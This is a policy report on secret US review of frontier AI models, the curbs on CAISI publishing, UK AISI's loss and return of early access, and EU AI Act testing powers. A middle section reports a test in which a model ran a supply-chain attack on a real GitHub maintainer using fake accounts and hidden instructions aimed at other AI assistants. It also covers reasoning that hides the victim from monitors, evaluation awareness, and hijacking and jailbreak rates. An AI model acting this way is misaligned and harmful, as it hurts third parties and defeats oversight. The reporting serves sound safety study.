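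Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considered the order a step in the right direction but saw a danger in this clause. In The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, he argues that the vague criteria for covered models and the government's role in choosing partners give the executive broad discretion, which it could use against companies. There is no public evidence that officials have excluded a company from the list for political reasons. Because both the list and the criteria are secret, though, a company would struggle to prove such a claim, as would officials to rebut it.

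### Later releases and the September commitments

On 3 September OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra, which it said surpassed Anthropic's best model (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). A phased release does not by itself show that the government was involved. OpenAI had given two reasons for limiting the release of GPT-5.6, the officials' request and its own uncertainty about the model, and customers waiting for access cannot tell which is causing the delay. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 at first went only to selected American organisations, and that restriction does not by itself show government involvement either.

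Pressure to publish the framework grew after the Astra release. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued the administration in early September to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it. On 9 September, 28 groups asked Trump to release the framework. The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that it was still unpublished.

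At the end of September, after a meeting with Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. Companies are to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems, and have an independent committee of the board review progress reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

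The commitment could help independent evaluators, because a company that has promised an audit must give an auditor access. But it does not give any particular auditor a right to test a model, and it covers how companies control their models rather than who gets early access. The administration's public policy text therefore became more detailed on company conduct in September, while the rules for trusted partners stayed with the companies that had attended the briefings.

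### Is this licensing in practice?

Critics on the American right and left have called the system a licensing regime in all but name. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. The Center for American Progress argues that the clearance of GPT-5.6 formalised the practice of government approval for public releases. Ropes & Gray was milder, telling clients in June that the order was voluntary but that companies could come to be expected to follow the review periods and take part in the partner tier and the clearinghouse.

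GPT-5.6 never legally needed a licence, and OpenAI could have released it on 26 June without breaking any known rule. But the Commerce Department had shown on 12 June that it could take a model off the market in an evening, and in July Jeffrey Kessler hinted that BIS might use its powers again on developers who stayed out of the voluntary review process. Given that risk, a company's lawyers would treat the review as mandatory.

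The critics are right about the effect of the 13-day GPT-5.6 preview. OpenAI waited for officials' agreement before it sold the model to the public, and officials had a say over the first customers. Their charge fits the system since August less well. OpenAI's reservations, its public promise of a repeatable process and Altman's later praise all suggest real bargaining, and a phased launch in September does not prove that the government set the phases. There is no evidence yet of a company declining a request and releasing its model anyway. If one did so without consequences, the White House's description would look much better.

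The arrangement is worse than a licence in one respect, because it gives companies fewer procedural safeguards. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, expect a decision with reasons and appeal against a refusal. A company that defers to an informal request gives up all of these and keeps only the formal freedom to say no. The disclaimer in section 3 protects that freedom, but it also lets the government avoid the duties of a real licensing system.

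### The advantage for large firms

In a letter of 9 September, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that a framework shared only with the largest companies could shape the market in their favour and let them capture the regulator. The signatories include groups on the left, such as Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, and on the right, such as Americans for Prosperity and R Street. Stan (2026) makes the same case from the developers' side in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noting that the administration showed its preview to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source ones.

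Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could propose changes to the rules that would govern them, and they know how to plan a release around a review. A smaller company with a promising model may learn only late in development that officials consider the model covered, and it has fewer lawyers and staff with security clearances to deal with those officials. Nolan reports that open-model companies also worry that customers might come to prefer closed models because the government had examined them. Developers that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model.

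However, review delays the leading companies but not those that fall outside it. Nolan notes that the exemption could help companies trying to catch up, and sources told Axios that many firms with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. On 17 July, a week after GPT-5.6's release, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC described as having largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks responded that the United States would lose the race if it bogged itself down in rules that others ignored.

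The burden of review and the benefit of secrecy have opposing effects, and nobody has published figures showing which is larger. The harm from secrecy is easier to judge because it has no matching benefit for the public. Unless a startup has read the rules, it and its investors must guess whether they are a burden or a useful endorsement.

### Confidential review and time to patch

The argument for early review is that it gives defenders a head start on attackers, as Anthropic argued for Project Glasswing. A voluntary framework can also be set up quickly. Officials drew this one up in 60 days, while Duball describes Congress as deadlocked over AI legislation. BGR called voluntary review a workable starting point, though it expected some people to dislike the 30-day period.

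The protection such a period gives depends on how the partners use it. Anthropic found that checking and repairing flaws took longer than discovering them, so 13 days is enough to begin the most urgent repairs but hardly enough to finish a large number of them. The choice of partners matters more than their number. Twenty companies that maintain widely used software could protect millions of others by issuing patches, whereas twenty large customers would mostly protect themselves. OpenAI did not name its partners for the GPT-5.6 preview, so outsiders cannot tell which group they resembled.

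Open models further reduce the benefit of a head start on a closed model when they are nearly as good, because attackers can download them. This is one reason for officials to prefer a short preview with well-chosen partners to a long one. OpenAI's objection is also reasonable here, because every defender outside the group waits along with the attackers. The rural hospitals and community banks in section 2 of the order would gain from early patches, but few of them have the engineers to use a frontier model on their own code.

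There are good reasons to keep part of this work confidential. If officials published the benchmark, developers could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn which techniques worry the NSA. Companies also will not hand over unreleased models if their designs might leak. In its letter, the coalition acknowledged that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

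None of that explains why the procedure has to be secret. The administration could publish how a company applies to become a partner, what security it needs, which office decides and how long a decision takes without telling an attacker anything useful. It could also release the number and types of partners for each model without naming any vulnerable utility. Officials had already told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, so a public procedure would have been one of the few ways left for outsiders to judge whether the government was using its new influence fairly.

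## The order to stop publishing US government evaluations

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. CAISI resumed publishing within six weeks, but all its reports on particular models since then have been about Chinese ones. It still tests American models before release.

### The reported order

The Journal's story appeared on 9 June, a week after President Trump signed the executive order on frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises it. According to unnamed sources, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and others told CAISI to pause its public reports while officials put the executive order into effect. Officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological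 weapons. The sources expected CAISI to keep testing models for the government's own use.

Nobody has published the instruction, so outsiders do not know which reports it covered or when it was supposed to end. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the story to the Journal, but said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

*‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN article by Gold from late August, gave a broader account, also from unnamed sources. The sources said that the White House had asked CAISI to delete its May announcement of new testing agreements because it would conflict with the planned executive order, and that CAISI was then told to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. Any ban on meetings was not complete, because Transformer reports that CAISI's director met Anthropic and administration officials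 during the export-control dispute in June.

Fear of misuse may have been only one motive for stopping CAISI from publishing, since officials who wanted another agency in charge of testing would have had their own reasons to do so. According to the Journal's sources, some officials thought the executive order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, and Gold reports that some in the administration wanted the NSA to handle the testing.

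### What CAISI had published

In the year before the order, CAISI's reports on individual models covered Chinese ones, as the administration's AI Action Plan had directed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three models from China's DeepSeek with four American ones. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including private tests it built with universities and other agencies. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

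The differences in security were larger. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

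Lutnick said the report made it clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but its figure covered only one American model, which cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Readers could see how narrow this evidence was because CAISI had published its numbers as well as its conclusions.

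Later reports tracked how far behind Chinese developers were. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model was China's most capable when it was released in November 2025. On 1 May 2026, in its last model report before the order, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Such estimates help in decisions like whether to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to defenders, since the case for doing so depended on how soon other developers would have something similar.

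CAISI had already stopped publishing such evaluations of American models. NIST's list of its publications shows none since the joint tests with the United Kingdom in 2024. The June order therefore changed less than the news coverage implied, although it may have ended any plans to resume publishing them.

### What has appeared since June

CAISI's next report, on GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July. An assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed on 23 July and one of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 17 September. CAISI has also published guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's performance. The Associated Press's statement in November that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

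NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how a public report can correct a developer's claims. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI gave the model a new software test that could not have been in its training data, and the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

The same report contains cyber results for American models. ExploitBench gives a model a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and the patch for the flaw, and the model has to build the most powerful attack it can. Across 41 flaws, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. CAISI tested the American models through cloud services with some safeguards switched off. By including Mythos Preview, CAISI published a measure of a restricted American model's offensive ability five weeks after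 officials had reportedly told it to stop.

But the report included the American models only for comparison. It does not say what CAISI found when it tested them before release, or whether their developers fixed anything as a result.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. In one test, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers concluded that, once given a way in, it could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own. They also scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, slightly higher than in CAISI's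 report six days earlier. They did not explain the difference, but because both reports are public, outsiders can see it and ask about it.

Companies use these reports too. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cited CAISI's assessment alongside Anthropic's own tests. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic sells competing models, so its warning is easier to believe when a government tester has examined the same model. CAISI has no model to sell, though it isn't neutral between American and Chinese companies, since its mandate includes promoting American technology.

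The latest evaluations no longer cover censorship or propaganda. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on either, and the Kimi K3 assessment covers only cyber ability. On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick why. The AI Action Plan had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and to publish the results "as appropriate". Concern about hackers cannot explain the omission, because knowing that a model repeats propaganda does not help anyone break into a computer. CAISI may have had too few staff or too little time, but it has not given a reason.

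### Senator Budd's letter and the case for secrecy

On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked for CAISI to be allowed to publish its research "to the extent possible". He wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He only copied in Lutnick, whose department contains CAISI, so he evidently believed the White House had made the decision.

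Budd's argument is mainly about competition with China. He writes that published findings help outside researchers and companies improve their own tests, and that the DeepSeek reports help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He does not object to the NSA's new role and wants the agency to work with CAISI. He accepts that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology, but he does not propose a rule for deciding what is safe to publish. He reads the June executive order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers.

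Officials have not made a detailed public case for secrecy, but one obvious argument is that attackers can use a report on cyber ability to choose a model and learn which safeguards will not stop them. CAISI disclosed that GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten exploit-building tasks, and that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards. This could save an inexperienced attacker time, but a skilled one could download the model and find out directly, and businesses can learn about the danger from the same report.

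Secrecy offers more protection when attackers cannot test the model themselves. Before an American company releases a model, CAISI may know about weaknesses that nobody outside the company and the government could discover. Publishing them before the company has fixed them would be reckless. This could justify CAISI in saying less about unreleased American models than about open Chinese ones, but not in saying nothing about American models once they are on sale, when attackers can test them and customers have to decide whether to trust them.

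### What CAISI could publish safely

CAISI already publishes useful results while leaving out dangerous details. In its GLM-5.2 report, it gives scores, margins of error and a description of each test, but keeps some test questions private. For example, it describes a set of 30 malicious cyber requests, on subjects such as sabotage and evading defences, without printing them all. In biology, it measured whether models answered sensitive questions and how detailed the answers were, but not whether they were correct. A ranking by accuracy would have been more useful to someone choosing a model to help build a weapon.

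CAISI could treat American models the same way. After a release, it could say which versions it had tested, for how long and with what access, give overall scores, and list the problems the developer had fixed. It would hold back working exploits, the text of new jailbreaks and any unfixed flaws. It could publish in full most findings about deception, cheating or whether a model recognises tests, since they give attackers little to use.

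Some results would still be difficult to publish safely. If an unreleased model could help with a step in weapons design that no other model could manage, a foreign intelligence service might learn from even a single score that the model was worth stealing. CAISI might then have to wait until after release and report only that the model had shown a dangerous ability and that the developer had added protections. Readers would have to trust CAISI for much of this, and their trust would depend partly on who controls it.

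### Who runs CAISI

CAISI has had unstable leadership since April, when the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director and replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process. An unnamed department official said it had decided to go in a different direction. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, which people attributed partly to its hostility towards Anthropic. No official has confirmed that motive.

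Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, left CAISI in July after about three months as director. In *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, Johnson reports that the Commerce Department confirmed his departure but did not explain it. Axios' sources said he had resigned. Khanna also writes that Fall resigned, but later in the same letter refers to reports that the White House ousted him. NIST director Arvind Raman also became acting director of CAISI, which still had no permanent head in early November.

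On paper, CAISI answers to Raman, who is currently director of both CAISI and NIST. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated on 30 September, describes CAISI as a research unit "reporting directly to the NIST Director".

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a 12 October article in The Information, reports that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The article's source, a White House official, attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If that is right, Cairncross was already helping to manage CAISI when he reportedly helped stop its reports in June.

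*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, describes informal reporting to a White House office. It relied on two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The report may describe the same plan as The Information's article or a looser version of it. The two news organisations cited different kinds of sources, which makes the general account more credible, but neither the White House nor the Commerce Department has published a new reporting line.

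In October, Trump also set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. That month, according to Reuters, he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as AI czar to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. Neither Reuters nor the Associated Press says the task force controls CAISI. But the task force is another group with influence over AI policy, and an intelligence chief is unlikely to push for publishing more evaluations.

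Critics told the Associated Press that political officials might change or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. CAISI's regular budget is $10 million a year, and NIST says none of the center's six teams is hiring.

No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, and CAISI's recent work gives some reason to doubt that anyone has. In July, CAISI reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried had worked on GLM-5.2, and that the model seemed more robust than other Chinese open models. Officials who wanted CAISI to make Chinese AI look bad would be unlikely to have chosen that result. Suppression is harder to rule out. Outsiders can use CAISI's reports since June to check what it says about Chinese models, but they cannot tell whether CAISI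 has found serious faults in an American model and been told to keep them private.

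## The UK AI Security Institute's loss and recovery of early access

UK AISI publishes its findings on American models, but it can test them before release only if the developer agrees. In September 2026, the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. Less than three weeks later, a British newspaper reported that the administration had dropped the request. This is the clearest known case of one government controlling which models another can test.

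### Access without a legal right

The British government set up the institute in 2023, after the world's first AI safety summit. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no law requires developers to give it their models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading developers have voluntarily let the institute test their models before release, and that Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

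The voluntary system worked well for Britain at first. The institute had access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, while the European Commission was still asking for it. But the institute had no protection if a company changed its mind or if someone with more power over the company objected.

Buying access after release is a poor substitute for early access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with some safety filters off. The institute needs the developer's help to do this, even once a model is on sale. If a developer offers a model only to approved partners, the institute can't buy access.

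### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved members of Project Glasswing, with looser safeguards than its public models. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic declined to submit the model to UK AISI although similar American organisations had access. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

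In its announcement, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was coordinating with the US government to add more partners, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible. Anthropic did not say that officials had told it to exclude the British testers. But it had worked with the testers for two years and would hardly have needed the US government's help to send them another model, unless the government had a say in who received it. Anthropic also had good reason to be careful, because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from the company's newest models in June.

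### The September request

Politico reported on 24 September that the request to OpenAI and Anthropic came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). Its sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, as did OpenAI to Bloomberg.

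The senior official justified this to Politico by saying that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also said that the developers were "American companies" and that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

If that was the policy, it had not previously kept British testers out. UK AISI tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists weaknesses that the institute found. Perhaps American officials had gone first in those cases and left the British enough time to test. The September request would then have applied an existing rule more strictly.

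Nobody has published the request or its date, so its connection with Mythos 5.1 is uncertain. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the request prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. The model came out more than three weeks before the request became public, but officials may have made the request much earlier.

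It is also unclear which other models the request affected. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interprets the request as covering these models, which were already on sale when Politico published its story. OpenAI had not cut the institute off completely, since UK AISI published a report on GPT-6 Astra that month. However, the institute may have begun its tests after OpenAI started releasing the model.

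Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it did not have access to Anthropic's model. He had no legal power to require access.

### Was the reversal real?

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher's summary, the administration restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately. Politico's account of the original request named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

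The reversal had weaker official confirmation than the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), another Reuters story, attributes the news only to the Telegraph. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The institute's later work is better evidence that it regained early access. By 23 October it had published results on Mythos 5.1, which it had lacked in September. In December it reported on a version of Mythos 5.2 that it had tested before Anthropic released the model in November, so Anthropic, at least, had given it early access again. The evidence for OpenAI and Google DeepMind is weaker, because the institute's December research mentions testing before release but does not show which company supplied which model after the reversal.

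No conditions have become public. The September request was for a delay, so reversing it could mean that the two governments now test at the same time, or only that the American review no longer takes up all the time before release. It is not known whether Washington can still object to a particular model or limits what the institute may publish. Reuters described developers as free to share models with Britain without "running afoul" of the administration, but officials could withdraw that permission as informally as they gave it.

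### What Mythos 5 did in a cyber test

The institute's October findings came from a test that went wrong in July. UK AISI set several models a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times, and the models had access to the open internet. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems and contained the incident within about an hour.

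In 10 of the runs, a model had acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, out of 43 attempts with that model. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as it usually did then, and the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its public models were off.

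In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target uses. It picked a project unrelated to the challenge on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, a real person, to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) records that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

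Mythos 5 had called the maintainer a "persona", as if the testers had invented this person for the exercise. An attack based on that mistake would be less worrying than one that disregarded the harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. During long tasks, a model's earlier work is periodically condensed into a summary from which it continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and unconnected to the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system simulated the replies from websites and tools, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, the researchers asked the model whether continuing would harm a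 real person.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the task. While working on the task, however, it still prepared or carried out the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 additions, although that information should have led it not to attack. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, but its size depended on the question. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they had said a real person would be harmed. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

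The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent planted by the testers because the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reasoning, and every instance they found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks over judging evidence properly, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm it.

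This matters for oversight because developers often use one AI model to check another's reasoning and raise an alarm if something is wrong. If the reasoning describes a real victim as part of an exercise, the monitor may accept that description and raise no alarm. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident in its tests for this reason.

The institute then built 100 simulated security challenges to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 did so in 1%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The rate for Mythos 5.1 was 0.3%, or one run in 300.

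Those figures suggest that Mythos 5.1 may be far safer than its predecessor. But newer Anthropic models also recognised much more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of its runs that the responses from its tools were fabricated, so its attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do to real people.

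Ordinary customers could not have done this research. The institute had every model's full chain of thought and ran all the models with their cyberattack filters turned off. A few researchers at the institute and at Anthropic also examined the unredacted transcripts of the incident, which the institute was sharing with METR for an independent review.

Still, Mythos 5 came out in June, before the July test, so the episode shows the value of deep access more than of early access. The results on Mythos 5.1 are a stronger argument for early testing, because they came out more than seven weeks after Glasswing members had started using the model. With earlier access, the institute might have been able to give Anthropic and those members the same comparison, and the same warning about how to read it, before the launch.

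### A pre-release model that often suspected a test

The institute did get access to Mythos 5.2 before release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the October study, Mythos 5 had raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. The tests may not have been identical, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

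A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, as Apollo's experiment with o3 suggested. Good results from Mythos 5.2 are therefore less reassuring than the same results would have been from Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2's suspicion does not show that it was hiding anything, since it could have behaved just as well without suspecting a test. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as part of a wider trend in which many of the properties that help people catch misconduct by AI agents have weakened in the institute's tests since May. Some weakened faster than the institute expected.

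Anthropic measured the same tendency differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a figure of 43% from the model's system card, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and counted only cases in which the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The British figure includes cases in which the model merely considered that it might be in a test, so the two figures are compatible. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

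Anthropic's measure requires access to the model's internals, while the institute's shows how often the suspicion of being tested came up at all. A reader who saw only Anthropic's 43% figure might think that Mythos 5.2 mistook most of its tests for real situations.

### Should American systems come first?

The American position has a serious argument behind it. The US government is responsible for its own networks first, and, as with Project Glasswing, every additional organisation with access adds to the risk of a leak.

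The July incident gave US officials a specific reason to worry about the British institute. Its testers had given a powerful model access to the open internet with its safeguards off, and discovered only afterwards that it had attacked third parties. US officials do not appear to have raised this argument in public. It would have been fair, although American companies had similar failures. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same month, and Anthropic disclosed incidents in its own cyber tests. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests, and says it has improved its isolation and monitoring of models.

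Leaving out British testers would also do little to prevent theft from the AI companies themselves, which may be the biggest theft risk. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, told the Guardian that the companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, the model is vulnerable even before British testers receive access.

A larger problem is that the official's reason applies better to users than to testers. American defenders need the model early to secure American systems early, but the British institute does not have to wait for that reason. Both can work at the same time, as CAISI and UK AISI did when they tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July.

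Waiting can also use up most of the time for testing before a launch. Under the June executive order, the US government may have a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. If British testers start only when the American review ends, they may have a few days before the launch, or none, which would not be enough to build new tests like those in the October study.

The British argue that a second team of experts finds problems the first one misses. UK AISI is also larger than CAISI and, as the October study shows, examines misconduct by American models and publishes the results. Making the British wait for the American review therefore puts the smaller and less open team first.

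That argument also has limits. The public evidence does not show that a British finding changed Mythos 5.2 before its release, and the institute cannot make a company fix anything. The US government may also know about threats that the British do not, and a short head start for American defenders would be reasonable. But officials have given no reason why that head start should also exclude an allied tester. The British have the stronger case unless US officials can identify a leak risk specific to the institute.

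### Countries with less expertise or influence

Britain was unusually well placed to get its access back. Its institute had worked with the leading developers for years, its AI minister lobbied the administration, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, met Trump at the United Nations on 22 September. Britain will also hold the G20 presidency next year. Even so, it seems to have regained access as a favour, on unpublished terms.

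Most countries have much less to offer. A government without skilled testers cannot promise a developer useful findings, and American officials would have less reason to make an exception for it. A large market alone does not guarantee quick access, since the EU's cybersecurity agency waited three months for Mythos 5.

A country that works with several developers has some protection if one of them refuses access. In June, while export controls kept foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expanded its partnerships with organisations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the EU. Such countries are still vulnerable to a request like the one in September, which went to both companies at once.

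When Britain is denied early access, governments that will never test a frontier model themselves also lose a source of information about what these models can do. Chatham House considers such information critical for regulators and officials. CAISI publishes so little about American models that the British reports are one of the few government sources a regulator in a smaller country can consult.

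Britain could try to make the institute's access a legal right instead of a favour. The changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that Narayan was preparing in October would tighten the rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches, but would not give the institute a right to test models. A law that did so could bind companies that want to do business in Britain, but not the US government. If the Commerce Department again required a licence for foreign access, a developer might have to break either British or American law, or keep its model out of Britain.

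## European law: a legal claim to test models

The European Union's AI Act, unlike any British law, lets the European Commission require a developer to open a model to testers and fine a company that refuses. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, but there is no public sign that it has demanded access to a model. The power is weakest before a model goes on sale in Europe, which is when early testers most need it.

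### What the Commission can demand

The act's strictest rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a figure the developer can work out in advance. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the dangers the rules cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

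The European Commission's AI Office usually starts by talking to the company, an approach the Commission calls "a first tool of choice" in its explanation of the new powers. If these discussions don't produce enough information, the Office can formally demand it and fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the foundation of the whole system, because officials cannot judge whether a company is complying unless they know what its model can do and how the company trained it.

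The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Its request for access must include the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. The White House published nothing comparable when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

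The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to ask for much more than API access, including source code, weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. They can ask for any access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, which would stop the company from learning the test questions and training its next model on them.

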